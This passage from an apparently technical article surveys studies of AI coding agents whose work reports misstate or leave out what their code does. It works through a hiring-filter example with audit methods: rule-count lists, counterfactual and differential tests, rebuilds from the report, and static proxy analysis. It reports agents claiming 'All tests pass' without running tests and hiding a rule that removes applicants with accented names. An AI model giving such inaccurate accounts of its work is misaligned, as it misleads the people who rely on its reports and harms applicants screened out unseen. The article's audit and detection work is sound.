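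The formula also misses cases that meet its own definition. In a sample of 600 human-labelled pull requests, it found 54.8% of the misaligned ones (its recall), and 74.2% of those it flagged were misaligned (its precision). A rough correction for both gives 406 × 0.742 / 0.548 ≈ 550 pull requests, or 2.4%. The sample wasn't a simple random one, so the recall across all 23,247 could be lower. Still, missed cases seem unlikely to account for most of the gap between 2% and 37%.

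An auditor of hiring filters would want to know how often an agent's report misstates or leaves out at least one rule that removes people, but no study in the table measures this.

### Descriptions that match the code overall

Two other studies of pull requests reached a more favourable conclusion. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared descriptions with code in 24,014 pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. On one such measure, based on the model CodeBERT, similarity averaged 0.936 for agents' pull requests and 0.929 for people's, out of a maximum of 1. Agents also scored slightly higher on the other measures.

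Pham and Ghaleb (2026) found more mixed results in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*. A pull request consists of one or more commits, which are saved steps in the work, each with its own message. Agents described single commits better than people did, with a median similarity of 0.72 compared with 0.68, but summarised whole pull requests slightly worse, at 0.86 compared with 0.88. The difference in summaries is small, but a summary is closer than a commit message to what a personnel officer receives.

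Ogenrwot and Businge's favourable result doesn't contradict the 1.7%. It also covers only accepted pull requests. Gong and colleagues found that projects accepted 28% of highly inconsistent pull requests, compared with 80% of the rest, so Ogenrwot and Businge's sample probably excluded many of the worst descriptions.

Similarity scores of this kind are very unlikely to reveal one missing criterion. Half of the agents' CodeBERT scores lie between 0.914 and 0.961, so even quite different descriptions get nearly the same score. To test the method, researchers could take accurate descriptions of many filters, delete the sentence about one rule from each, and check whether the score falls by more than its usual variation. Neither study did this. Gong and colleagues tried a similarity model on the easier task of finding clearly misaligned descriptions. It flagged 60% of all pull requests, and in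 the labelled sample only 8.3% of its flags were correct.

The clerk's report also repeats the words `qualified`, `recent_experience` and `available`, which should raise its similarity to the code even though those variable names are misleading. Adding "and dropped malformed rows" would raise it again, because the comment on line 4 uses the same words, but the officer would still not know about O'Neill. The summary scores in Pham and Ghaleb can miss omissions too, because they compare the description with the commit messages and not with the code. If both leave out the same rule, the omission does not lower the score. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that similarity may not capture factual correctness.

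### From software to screening

All the rates so far come from software work, and none of the studies tested an agent that screens people. A few smaller studies of data analysis come closer. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* gives an invented example of an agent that claims to have excluded trial accounts from a calculation when its database query includes them. It also reports a test of Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 database questions. When the model first wrote a short summary of its plan, 83% of its queries ran, but the answer was consistent with both the summary and the query in only 67% of cases. Without a summary, both figures were 84%. In roughly one case in six, then, the query seems not to have done what the summary described, although the automatic checker may have rejected some equivalent queries.

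In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), experts read agents' reports on multi-stage analyses. Where an agent should have stopped because its evidence was invalid, it acted on that evidence anyway an estimated 47% of the time. The range is wide, from 31% to 61%, because the experts examined only 40 such decisions. Similarly, in the audit by Yan and colleagues, most of the failed analyses ended in a normal-looking answer.

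Reports on screening could be better than reports on coding sessions. A coding session may contain dozens of actions, so a readable report has to leave out most of them. The clerk's script has only four rules that remove people, so the agent could have described them all in a short paragraph.

Other differences suggest the opposite. A developer who reads that a database error is fixed can restart the program and see the error again. The personnel officer gets no such signal from a bad shortlist. Even in software, Yang and colleagues found that users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to deal with a false claim, and that average covers only cases that somebody had noticed. The developers in SWE-chat could also read code, and they had chosen to record their work in public projects.

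The four kinds of gap will almost certainly occur in screening, because they arise whenever someone summarises a program. How often they occur there is unknown, and we can't assume that 37% of shortlists come with a false report.

### Asking the agent

The easiest way to recover what a report leaves out is to ask the agent. At each stage of their test, Xu and colleagues copied the session and put the questions to the agent itself. It answered 93.6% correctly, slightly better than a reader with the full record. The agent therefore still had access to most of what its reports had left out, which suggests that much of the loss comes from how agents write reports rather than from forgetting.

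The figure is less reassuring for the personnel officer. The researchers wrote their questions from the full record, so they knew what to ask about. An officer who doesn't know about line 4 won't ask whether the script removed people with accents in their names. A general question might work, such as "List every condition that removed an applicant, including any data cleaning", but Xu and colleagues didn't test one. The copied sessions also kept everything the agent had read and done. If the officer asks a week later in a new session, the agent will have only the files that remain, and no record of how many people line 4 removed, because the script never counted them.

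Asking in advance for a fuller report also helps if the request is specific. Xu and colleagues added summaries to the original reports and measured the recovery of facts that a reader couldn't infer. Recovery was 1.7% with the original reports alone, 3.1% with an ordinary summary added, 28.1% when the researchers asked for a structured summary, and 60.2% when they named the kinds of fact that reports tend to lose. Much of the gain came from extra length, since the last kind of summary was more than three times as long as the ordinary one. In a separate test that kept total length about the same, naming the kinds of fact had no clear advantage over an ordinary rewrite. A report on a filter with four rules has plenty of room for the extra length.

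### Checking each claim against the record

A second model can compare the report with the log. Yang and colleagues built such a checker, FaithDetector, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It checks each claim in a report for the types of error the researchers had found and gives evidence for each verdict. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same report and log and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The researchers tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

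| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Overall score (macro-F1) | 93.1% | 80.4% |

Macro-F1 combines the rates of missed cases and false alarms, and gives faithful and unfaithful claims equal weight. The published scores imply about 484 unfaithful claims, of which FaithDetector found about 421 and the baseline about 289. FaithDetector also raised fewer false alarms, about 42 against the baseline's 78. The improvement is large, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the list of error types from that of the more detailed procedure. The researchers also warn that their labels may share errors with the detector.

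Not every model makes a good checker. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5 to decide whether the log supported an agent's claim, then judged 99 of the same claims by hand. The model accepted 67% of them, while the researchers accepted only 36%. One agent had reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched through the test files. Before a company uses a model as a checker, it should try the model on reports that a person has already checked.

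Even a perfect checker of claims would miss line 4, because the agent's account makes no claim about names. It could flag "qualifications", and perhaps "recent experience". To find an omission, a checker has to start from each line of the script that removes rows and look for a sentence that describes it.

### A list of rules and removals

The agent can do much of that work in advance if the officer requires a list of every rule with the number of applicants it removed. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026), a study of systems that search code for security flaws and sometimes skip files without reporting it, provides a useful test for such a list. The study counts a skipped file as disclosed if the output either names the file or contains a count of skipped files that changed because of it and that a reader can connect to it. A smaller total isn't enough, because a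 report of seven files instead of eight doesn't show which one is missing. By this standard, a shortlist of 120 names doesn't disclose the removal of the other 880 applicants.

For the clerk's script, a few lines of Python can produce the counts. They have to run before line 4, while `rows` still holds all 1,000 applicants:

```
rules = {
    "name has only A-Z and spaces": lambda r: re.fullmatch("[A-Za-z ]+", r["name"]),
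    "graduated in 2012 or later":   lambda r: int(r["grad_year"]) >= 2012,
    "longest gap ever <= 6 months": lambda r: int(r["longest_gap_months"]) <= 6,
    "lives within 15 km":           lambda r: float(r["distance_km"]) <= 15,
}
left = rows
for label, test in rules.items():
    passed = [r for r in left if test(r)]
    alone = sum(1 for r in rows if not test(r))
    print(label, len(left) - len(passed), alone)
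    left = passed
```

For each rule, the program prints how many people it removes when the rules run in order, and how many it would remove if it ran alone on the full file. Suppose it gives these results:

| Line | Rule | Removed in order | Removed if run alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Name has only the letters A to Z and spaces | 70 | 70 |
| 7 | Graduated in 2012 or later | 600 | 645 |
| 8 | Longest gap ever is six months or less | 80 | 290 |
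| 9 | Lives within 15 km | 130 | 520 |

The numbers removed at each successive step add up to 880, so the officer can check that the list accounts for everyone. If the agent had left out line 4, the total would be 70 short. An error in the list is therefore much easier to notice than an error in a sentence about criteria, provided that someone compares the total with the number of applications.

The number of people who fail each rule is also necessary, because the number each rule removes depends on the order of the rules. Line 8, the gap rule, removed 80 people, but 290 fail it. An officer who saw only the 80 might decide that the rule wasn't worth discussing.

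The labels can still mislead. An agent could print "recent experience: 80" with the correct count but the wrong description. It is safest to print the condition from the code beside the plain-language label, so that a colleague who knows Python can compare them. For a stricter test, an auditor can have someone rebuild the filter from the list alone to see whether it selects the same people.

No published study has tested such lists on hiring filters. The nearest evidence is the database test in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, where the model had to write a structured list of its tables, filters and calculations before writing the query. With this list, 82% of the queries ran and 82% of the answers were consistent with what the model had declared, whereas the two rates differed when the model wrote a prose summary. The checker still found some queries that lacked a filter or didn't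 match the list, and a single test of one small model is weak evidence.

A complete list also leaves the judgement to the officer. Line 4 might appear as "malformed names removed: 70", and a busy reader could accept that, even though 70 malformed names is surprisingly many for a file of 1,000.

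## Testing the filter on altered applicants and rival versions

Even a complete list of rules is still the agent's own description of the script, which an auditor can check by running the script. Software tests usually compare a program's output with the right answer, but nobody knows which 120 of the 1,000 applicants for the clerk's job are the strongest. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, describe metamorphic testing, which does not require a known right answer. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, or no effect, and checks whether the output matches that expectation. If an applicant retypes her name without its accents, for example, her result should stay the same.

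### Changing one thing about an applicant

Counterfactual tests work this way. To test a filter script, an auditor can follow these steps:

1. Save copies of the script, its input file and its settings, including the versions of Python and any libraries.
2. Run the script on the saved file and check that the same 120 people come out.
3. Pick applicants who are close to one cut-off and pass every other rule.
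4. Copy one of them and change one characteristic.
5. Run the script on the copy, and record a flip if the result changes.
6. Compare what each rule returns before and after the change, to find the line responsible.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for each applicant and characteristic.

If step 2 produces a different shortlist, a later flip may have nothing to do with the edit.

The clerk's script evaluates each row on its own, so the auditor can alter all 1,000 rows in one copy of the file and run the script once. A script that ranks people and keeps the top 120 needs a separate run for each altered applicant, because an applicant who moves into the top 120 pushes someone else out.

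An auditor who can't see the cut-offs can search for them. If an invented applicant passes with a graduation year of 2025 and fails with 1970, she tries a year halfway between and keeps halving the range. Six runs are enough to find a cut-off of 2012. The search assumes a single cut-off, but a rule that favours people between 30 and 50 has two.

On the clerk's script, the procedure gives results like these:

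| Applicant | Change | Before | After | Line responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 1,000 | Sex | Kept or rejected | The same | None |
| Graduated 2011, four-month gap, lives 6 km away | Graduation year to 2012 | Rejected | Kept | 7 |
| Graduated 2011, nine-month gap, lives 6 km away | Graduation year to 2012 | Rejected | Rejected | None |
| Elena Núñez, graduated 2014, three-month gap, lives 8 km away | Surname to Nunez | Rejected | Kept | 4 |

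Changing an applicant's sex doesn't change any result, because the script never reads it. Changing the graduation year by one can change a result, much as a more recent birth date did for the iTutorGroup applicant who reapplied. But the third applicant also fails the check on line 8, so changing her graduation year doesn't change her result. This is why step 3 requires applicants who pass every other rule.

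The script's rule concerns spelling, but the last row could mislead an auditor into thinking that it rejects Spanish names. She would need a few more edits to discover that the script accepts García only without the accent and O'Neill only without the apostrophe.

### The flip rate

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, turned this kind of test into a measurement. In their terms, a program discriminates causally if changing only a given characteristic can change its result. The score, or flip rate, is the share of inputs for which this happens:

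```
causal discrimination = inputs that some change in the characteristic would flip
                        --------------------------------------------------------

all inputs
```

Suppose 190 of the clerk's rejected applicants fail only line 7. They and the 120 people on the shortlist would all get a different result if their graduation year moved across the cut-off, so the flip rate is 310/1,000 = 31% for graduation year, compared with 0% for sex.

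The flip rate can reveal bias that a comparison of groups misses. Galhotra and colleagues imagine a lender that gives loans to 30% of purple applicants, chosen at random, and to the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. Both groups get loans at the same rate, but the lender treats them differently.

"Fairness Testing: Testing Software for Discrimination" introduces a testing tool, Themis, and applies it to 20 programs that predict income or creditworthiness, 12 of them designed to avoid discrimination. One program was supposed to treat men and women fairly, and the success rates of the two groups differed by only 0.52 percentage points. Yet changing only gender flipped the result for 11.27% of the people tested. Most of these flips must have cancelled out, with some favouring men and others women.

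Testing every possible person would take too long, so Themis generates people at random from a description of the valid inputs. It changes the characteristic, counts the flips and calculates a margin of error as it goes:

```
margin = z × √(p × (1 - p) / r)
```

Here p is the share of people flipped so far, r is the number tested, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Themis stops when the margin falls below a limit the user sets. With a flip rate of 31%, Themis would need to test about 330 people to get the margin below five points.

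This stopping rule can make Themis quit too early, because p and the margin are both 0 until someone flips, however few people it has tested. A minimum sample size stops it from quitting at once, but that minimum then determines how rare a rule it can reliably find. The scores are also estimates. For one program, the published difference between men's and women's success rates is 8.90 points and the flip rate is 7.20%, although Galhotra and colleagues prove that the exact difference can't exceed the exact flip rate.

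Themis also treats every field as a set of categories. If an auditor grouped graduation years into five-year bands, the 2012 cut-off would fall inside the 2010 to 2014 band, and that band's result would depend on which year she chose to represent it.

The flip rate also depends on who is in the test. Random combinations of fields don't resemble the people who apply for a clerk's job, so the company would learn more from its own file. Galhotra and colleagues call a score for a limited population "apparent" discrimination, and the 31% is such a score.

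### Changing several fields together

The 0% for sex is accurate, but half of the women who applied have had an employment gap of more than six months, compared with 15% of the men. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that attributes can be related. Education goes with age, for example, so changing one without the other can produce people unlike any real applicant.

A more realistic test changes a bundle of fields. To compare each man on the shortlist with a similar woman, the auditor would change his sex and also his longest gap. The result then depends entirely on the gap she chooses:

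| Gap given to each man's female counterpart | How many of the 96 lose their place |
|---|---|
| The same as his | 0 |
| Drawn at random from women who graduated in 2012 or later, if 40% of them have a long gap | About 38 |
| Drawn at random from all 400 women | About 48 |
| Nine months, for maternity leave | 96 |

The script is the same in every row, and only the auditor's idea of a comparable woman changes. If the auditor copies the man's own gap, the test is for direct discrimination. Giving every woman a nine-month gap relies on the stereotype that all women are mothers who took leave. The second row is the most defensible because it uses real applicants at a similar career stage, but women with that man's exact work history might still have fewer gaps than other recent graduates.

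Galhotra and colleagues prove that adding fields to a bundle can never lower the flip rate, because every flip that one field can cause is still possible when others are added. In the program designed to be fair to men and women, the rate rose from 11% for gender alone to 77% for gender, marital status and race together. An auditor could therefore produce an alarming figure by choosing a large enough bundle. Auditors can guard against this by fixing the bundles before running the test, taking the values from real people and publishing the results for single fields as well. Having a model invent the bundles wouldn't avoid the problem, since Du and colleagues found stereotypes in test cases written by models.

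### Taking out one rule

A differential test avoids invented people altogether. The auditor runs two versions of a script on the same real applicants and examines everyone on whom they disagree. The easiest rival to make is a copy of the clerk's script with one rule removed. Suppose the four copies give these results:

| Version | People kept | Women | Men | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 24 | 96 | 0.38 |
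| Without line 4 (names) | 129 | 27 | 102 | 0.40 |
| Without line 7 (graduation year) | 310 | 70 | 240 | 0.44 |
| Without line 8 (employment gap) | 150 | 42 | 108 | 0.58 |
| Without line 9 (distance) | 250 | 60 | 190 | 0.47 |

The graduation rule excludes the most people, but the gap rule lowers women's chances relative to men's the most. The 0.58 figure also replaces the earlier estimates of 0.52 and 0.64. Removing any one rule doesn't bring the ratio near 0.8, so the company can't fix the script by deleting one line.

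Together, the four copies bring back 9 + 190 + 30 + 130 = 359 people. The other 521 rejected applicants fail at least two rules, so removing one doesn't help them. Four rules have only 16 combinations, so the auditor could try them all in a few minutes. A script with 20 rules has more than a million combinations, so she might settle for removing each of the 190 possible pairs.

### Asking for the script again

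The officer could also give an agent the same request in ten new sessions and compare the scripts. Programmers use this method to find errors. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, a 2026 paper on choosing between generated programs, explains that if two programs written to the same specification give different outputs, at least one must have a bug.

That reasoning doesn't apply to the clerk's job, because "the strongest applicants" doesn't specify a right answer. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) is a closer parallel. It looked for gaps in the written rules for mobile networks and found 60 cases where two independently built programs behaved differently. In one case, the rules didn't cover a message about a session that was no longer active, and one program closed a single session while the other disconnected the device.

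Disagreements between the ten scripts would also show the officer what the request left open. If five scripts keep an applicant and five reject her, whether she gets an interview depends on which script happened to run. *CornerCase* (2026) points out that some disagreements between programs are uninteresting because the specification allows either behaviour. In hiring, the choice between two permissible rules still decides who gets an interview, so the officer should make that choice deliberately.

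Comparing scripts can't reveal a rule that they all share. If a model writes a gap rule 95% of the time, the chance that ten scripts all contain one is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%, and the comparison will then show no disagreement about whether to have the rule. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) suggests that shared faults are common. The study tested 48 versions of a missile-defence program, which agents had written from a specification, on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

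Using different models helps somewhat. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested majority voting among several programs on 224 problems. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but groups written by a single model achieved less than 30%.

Both studies used problems with right answers, where voting can correct an isolated mistake. Ron and colleagues found that a vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Voting would be risky for a shortlist, because if seven of the ten scripts reject people with long gaps, the vote will reject them too, and a shared bias will look like agreement.

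### Rebuilding the filter from the report

The company can test the work report as well as the script by asking someone who hasn't seen the code to write a new filter from the report alone. This could be a colleague who knows Python or a different model in a new session. The auditor then runs both filters on `applicants.csv`.

The agent's original report, that it "filtered on qualifications, recent experience and availability", doesn't contain enough information to rebuild the filter. Whoever tried would have to guess what counts as qualified, and the two shortlists might differ by hundreds of people. This would show that the report is too vague, but the name rule it left out would be hard to spot among the other differences.

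Suppose the officer asks for exact rules, and the agent replies that it kept people who graduated in 2012 or later, had no gap longer than six months and lived within 15 km. A colleague turns this into code, with `rows` holding all 1,000 applicants:

```
rebuilt = [r for r in rows
           if int(r["grad_year"]) >= 2012
           and int(r["longest_gap_months"]) <= 6
           and float(r["distance_km"]) <= 15]
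```

The rebuilt filter keeps 129 people, the original 120 and nine others who should have got through according to the agent's account. The officer prints the nine names and finds O'Neill, Muñoz, Núñez, Anne-Marie and five more with an accent, a hyphen or an apostrophe. Nobody on the original shortlist has one, so she can spot the undisclosed rule without reading any code. If the agent adds the name rule to its report and the colleague rebuilds the filter again, both versions should keep the same people.

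The name rule on line 4 removes 70 people, but 61 of them also fail another rule, so both filters reject them. The remaining nine names therefore understate the problem. If the company reused the script for a job without a graduation cut-off, the name rule would probably deny more people an interview.

The test also fails if the second programmer has the same habits as the first. A model that routinely drops "malformed" names might add the same pattern to the rebuilt filter unprompted, and the two shortlists would match. The colleague should implement only the rules stated in the report, and an auditor who uses a model should choose a different one from the model that wrote the original filter and check its code for added rules.

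### What studies of rebuilding have found

Researchers call this kind of test a round trip. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, had a model describe a piece of code, write new code from the description and run the original's tests on the result. They used this to measure the models' ability, not the honesty of their descriptions. The best model on a set of introductory programming problems succeeded on only 40.2% of round trips, but solved 75.6% of the problems when given the usual instructions. A rebuild can therefore fail because the model programs poorly or because the description is poor, and someone has to examine where the rebuild and the original disagree to find out which.

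A successful round trip can also mislead. Allamanis and colleagues note that a model could repeat the code as its description, and the rebuild would be perfect. A work report that pasted in all 15 lines would pass too, but the officer would understand the filter no better. They also repeat the second step with an empty description, to measure how much the real one contributed. The clerk's company could have someone write a filter from the request and the column names alone. If that filter matched the original as closely as the one built from the report, the report would have added little.

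Paltenghi and Chandra (2026), in *AfterVibe*, applied the idea to real work at Meta. They took 72 changes that developers had made with a coding agent, had a model write a specification of each one from the code and the conversation, and asked a second agent to rebuild the change without seeing either. They scored each rebuild from 0 to 6:

```
score = 3 × share of tests passed + 2 × share of required behaviours present
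        + 1 if the rebuild matches the original's intent overall
```

Rebuilds from the specifications averaged 5.06, compared with 4.23 for rebuilds from the developers' own summaries. The specifications were more than three times as long, which may explain part of the difference.

One of their examples closely resembles the clerk's report. A developer had changed a tool that deletes leftover records, and the summary correctly described the main idea. But it didn't mention that the tool should skip a customer only if two lists were both empty. The agent working from the summary wrote a tool that skipped the customer if either list was empty. That rebuild scored 0.5, while the one from the full specification scored 6.

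Paltenghi and Chandra also had agents rebuild each change three times. When two rebuilds from the same specification both failed, their code was almost as similar as when both succeeded. An unclear specification seems to push agents towards the same mistake, so an auditor can't assume that two matching rebuilds are correct.

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) likewise warns that a round trip doesn't always reliably show whether the first translation was correct. *LM2Alloy* (2026) avoids the round trip by having a model write one formal specification from a system's documentation and another from its code. It treats differences between the specifications as a sign that the documentation and code no longer match. For the clerk's filter, the first specification would come from the work report and the second from the code, and only the second would contain a rule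 about names.

### How many cases are enough

An auditor who tests random applicants may miss a rule that affects few of them. If a rule affects 1% of applicants, each random case has a 99% chance of missing it, and n cases all miss it with a probability of 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at 299 cases. Rarer rules need many more:

| Share of applicants affected | Cases for a 95% chance of finding the rule | Cases for a 99% chance |
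|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of random cases an auditor needs depends on the share of applicants whose result would change, which can be much smaller than the share who break the rule. Line 4 rejects 7% of the clerk's applicants, but correcting the spelling of their names would change the result for only the nine who pass everything else, or 0.9% of all applicants. The auditor would therefore need 332 random cases, rather than the 42 that would be enough if 7% of results changed. If she instead added an accent to the name of someone on the shortlist, she would find the rule on the first try.

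The script is fast enough that the auditor can also test the whole file. Problems that affect only people missing from the file are harder to find. If nobody in this year's file has an accented name, running the script on the original records won't reveal the problem in line 4, so she has to add unusual cases herself.

Counting the lines that a test runs, which is how programmers often measure coverage, can be almost meaningless for a filter. A single applicant who passes every rule makes the clerk's script run all 15 lines without showing whom the script rejects. The auditor needs at least one case on each side of every condition. A branch for unusual records, such as one that skips anyone with a blank graduation year, won't run unless the test includes such a record.

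Huang and colleagues get some of these cases from the code itself. Their system finds the values that a function compares with each field, adds values from other generated functions, and tries the combinations. If a function treats people over 50 differently, 50 appears in the code and therefore in the test. In a manual check of functions written by one model, the method caught 141 of 153 biases and raised no false alarms.

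Rules that combine conditions are harder to find. The script in the earlier example rejects women, but not men, for gaps of more than 24 months, so changing the sex of someone without such a gap does nothing, and neither does lengthening a man's gap. If changing the sex alters the result for 5% of applicants, an auditor who tests 59 random cases this way would probably find the rule. If the rule also applied only to people over 50, and a fifth of those with long gaps were that old, the auditor would need 299 cases.

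All-pairs testing can limit the work by covering every combination of values for every two fields. For ten fields with four values each, testing every combination would take 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cases, while a few dozen can cover all the pairs. These cases would catch a rule about sex and gaps but could miss one that also depends on age.

### Testing models and testing scripts

Most recent work on fairness testing examines what a model writes in reply to a prompt. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents CAFFE, which generates prompts that differ only in a sensitive attribute, then measures how similar the replies are in meaning. Each test states its purpose, any earlier conversation, the model's settings and the score that counts as fair. The paper reports that CAFFE detected up to 60% more fairness faults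 than an existing metamorphic method.

*GenFair* (Srinivasan and Abdel, 2025) generates more varied prompts by combining attributes, intensifying them and trying extreme values, then compares the tone of the replies. It reports a fault detection rate of 0.73 for GPT-4.0 and 0.69 for LLaMA 3.0, compared with 0.54 and 0.51 for prompts made from simple templates. A higher rate isn't necessarily better, because a change of tone can be harmless or random. The published temperature was 0.7, which normally makes replies vary, and each prompt ran only once.

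A filter script is easier to test in this respect because it either keeps an applicant or doesn't. The auditor doesn't have to measure tone or meaning, or set a threshold for how similar two replies should be. She can still test extreme values, as GenFair does, and keep a written record of settings, as CAFFE does.

| Method | What it tests | What it changes | What counts as a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
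| Themis (Galhotra and colleagues) | Any program that makes a decision | Chosen characteristics, alone or together | A different decision |
| The method of Huang and colleagues | Functions written by models | One sensitive attribute | A different result |
| Solar (Rabbi and colleagues) | Functions written by models | One of seven demographic attributes | A different result |
| CAFFE (Parziale and colleagues) | Replies from models | A sensitive attribute in the prompt | Replies that differ too much in meaning |
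| GenFair (Srinivasan and Abdel) | Replies from models | One or more attributes in the prompt | A different tone |

Only the first three methods run code that makes a decision, and an auditor could apply Themis to the clerk's script directly. None of the three would find the spelling rule on line 4 if she varied only sex, race and age. She would have to think to test spelling as well, or compare the script with a version that lacks the rule.

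Counterfactual tests are also the only one of these methods that researchers are known to have tried on generated decision code, and those researchers tested single functions rather than complete filters. Huang and colleagues generated five functions for each task, but they counted how many were biased and didn't compare whom each one would select. No known study removes rules one at a time from an agent's screening script or rebuilds the script from the agent's work report.

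## Analysing the program itself for proxies

A test shows only how a script treats the applicants an auditor thought to try. The auditor can also analyse the code without running it, a method called static analysis. Researchers who study biased code disagree about which approach to trust.

### Reading the logic or running the code

Sun and colleagues inspect a program's logic because test cases may not trigger every branch. Their scoring function, from FairCoder, checks for conditions on a sensitive attribute that directly change a score. Rabbi and colleagues measure bias by running each program on altered profiles of people, and conclude that bias in indirect logic is harder to handle with static analysis.

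Each approach can fail on code that an agent might easily write. These two lines give men an extra point without using a condition:

```
bonus = {"male": 1}
score += bonus.get(r["gender"], 0)
```

A checker that looks only for conditions would probably miss code that adds a point for one gender without using a condition, but changing an applicant's gender and comparing the scores would reveal the extra point. Reading the code works better for a rule that rejects women over 50 with an employment gap of more than 24 months, because the condition is in the text even if no such woman has ever applied.

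Reading the code also shows where a rule is, and running it shows how many people the rule affects. But neither team's method detects proxies, so neither would flag the gap rule in line 8 of the clerk's script.

### Listing the fields

A simple static check starts by turning the script into a syntax tree, which breaks each statement into its parts. Line 7 becomes an assignment to `qualified`, whose value is a comparison between `int(r["grad_year"])` and 2012. This program searches the tree for every column that the script reads by name:

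```
import ast
sensitive = {"sex", "gender", "race", "age", "birth_date", "disability"}
with open("filter.py", encoding="utf-8") as f:
    tree = ast.parse(f.read())
for node in ast.walk(tree):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Subscript) and isinstance(node.slice, ast.Constant):
        field = node.slice.value
        if isinstance(field, str):
            print(node.lineno, field, "SENSITIVE" if field in sensitive else "")
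```

For the clerk's script, it prints:

```
4 name
7 grad_year
8 longest_gap_months
9 distance_km
```

It finds no sensitive field, but anyone who reads the list can ask why a hiring rule needs a graduation year or a name.

A script can read a column without letting it affect the result, for example to print names in a log. To find the columns that do affect the result, the auditor works backwards from the output. Line 15 writes `shortlist`, and line 11 adds people to it only if the three variables in line 10 are true. Lines 7 to 9 set those variables from the graduation year, gap and distance. The loop in line 6 goes through `rows`, and the name rule in line 4 determines who is still in `rows`, so it selects people just as the other three rules do. Programmers call the result of this tracing a backward slice, and software can produce one for longer scripts.

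The short checker above looks for a column name in square brackets, so it would miss `r.get("sex")` and a column chosen by its position. It would also miss `df.dropna()`, which removes people without naming a column. A better checker could handle all three, but it would still need data beyond the code to detect that employment gaps are more common among women.

### Proxy use

*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) looks for proxies using both the program's text and data about people. Under its definition, a program uses a proxy for sex if one of its expressions is strongly associated with sex and influences the final decision.

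The first step is to split the program, p, into an intermediate expression, p1, and the remainder, p2. For one applicant, the clerk's script amounts to a single expression:

```
p:   name_ok and grad_year >= 2012 and longest_gap_months <= 6 and distance_km <= 15
p1:  longest_gap_months <= 6
p2:  name_ok and grad_year >= 2012 and u and distance_km <= 15
```

Here u marks the place where p1 was, and putting p1 back gives the original program.

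The second step measures the association between X, the result of p1, and Z, the sensitive attribute:

```
d(X, Z) = 1 - (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) / H(X, Z)
```

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about X and Z together, and H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains when Z is known. The association is 0 if X and Z are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

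A proxy must predict the protected attribute and be predicted by it. If only the last digit of a postcode is a proxy for race, Datta and colleagues don't want to count the whole postcode as one, because race doesn't predict the other digits. With enough columns, the data as a whole can predict almost any attribute, so a test that checked only whether the data predicts the attribute would flag most trained models.

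The third step measures influence. It takes two people, x and x′, at random from the population and gives x the result that p1 produces for x′:

```
influence(p1, p2) = Pr[ p2(x, p1(x)) ≠ p2(x, p1(x′)) ]
```

This is the probability that the swap changes the decision about x. The auditor chooses a threshold ε for association and a threshold δ for influence, and the algorithm tries every split:

```
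for each expression p1 in the program:
    for each way to cut p1 out, leaving p2:
        if influence(p1, p2) >= δ and d(p1's result, Z) >= ε:
            report (p1, p2)
```

A person then decides whether each reported proxy is acceptable, because some correlated criteria are relevant to the job.

### The employment-gap rule

The calculation for line 8 starts from these numbers:

| | Gap over six months | Six months or less |
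|---|---|---|
| Women | 200 | 200 |
| Men | 90 | 510 |

As shares of the 1,000 applicants, the four cells are 0.20, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.51. Entropy is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over the cells, which gives:

```
H(X, Z) = 1.737
H(X|Z)  = 0.766
H(Z|X)  = 0.868
d = 1 - (0.766 + 0.868) / 1.737 ≈ 0.059
```

Only the 150 applicants who pass the other three rules can be affected by a swap. Of these, 120 also pass the gap rule, and each would lose her place if she received the result of one of the 290 people with a long gap. The other 30 fail the gap rule, and each would get a place with the result of one of the remaining 710:

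```
influence = 0.120 × 0.29 + 0.030 × 0.71 ≈ 0.056
```

The algorithm reports line 8 with both thresholds at 0.05 but misses it with both at 0.1, even though the rule's impact ratio of 0.59 is far below the four-fifths guideline. The association is small because it measures how well sex and the gap result predict each other, and half of the women pass. The script's final decision has an association with sex of only about 0.012, although women get through 0.375 times as often as men. Most applicants of either sex fail, so the decision reveals little about an applicant's sex. An auditor therefore can't treat ε as a limit on unequal treatment.

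The influence threshold can also hide a rule. The earlier counts give these figures for the four rules:

| Line | Rule | Applicants who pass the other three rules | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Name | 129 | 0.017 |
| 7 | Graduation year | 310 | 0.145 |
| 8 | Employment gap | 150 | 0.056 |
| 9 | Distance | 250 | 0.125 |

If δ is 0.05, the algorithm will never report the name rule by itself, however closely that rule is associated with ethnicity. Most of the people line 4 rejects also fail another rule, so the swap rarely changes a decision.

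### What the method found

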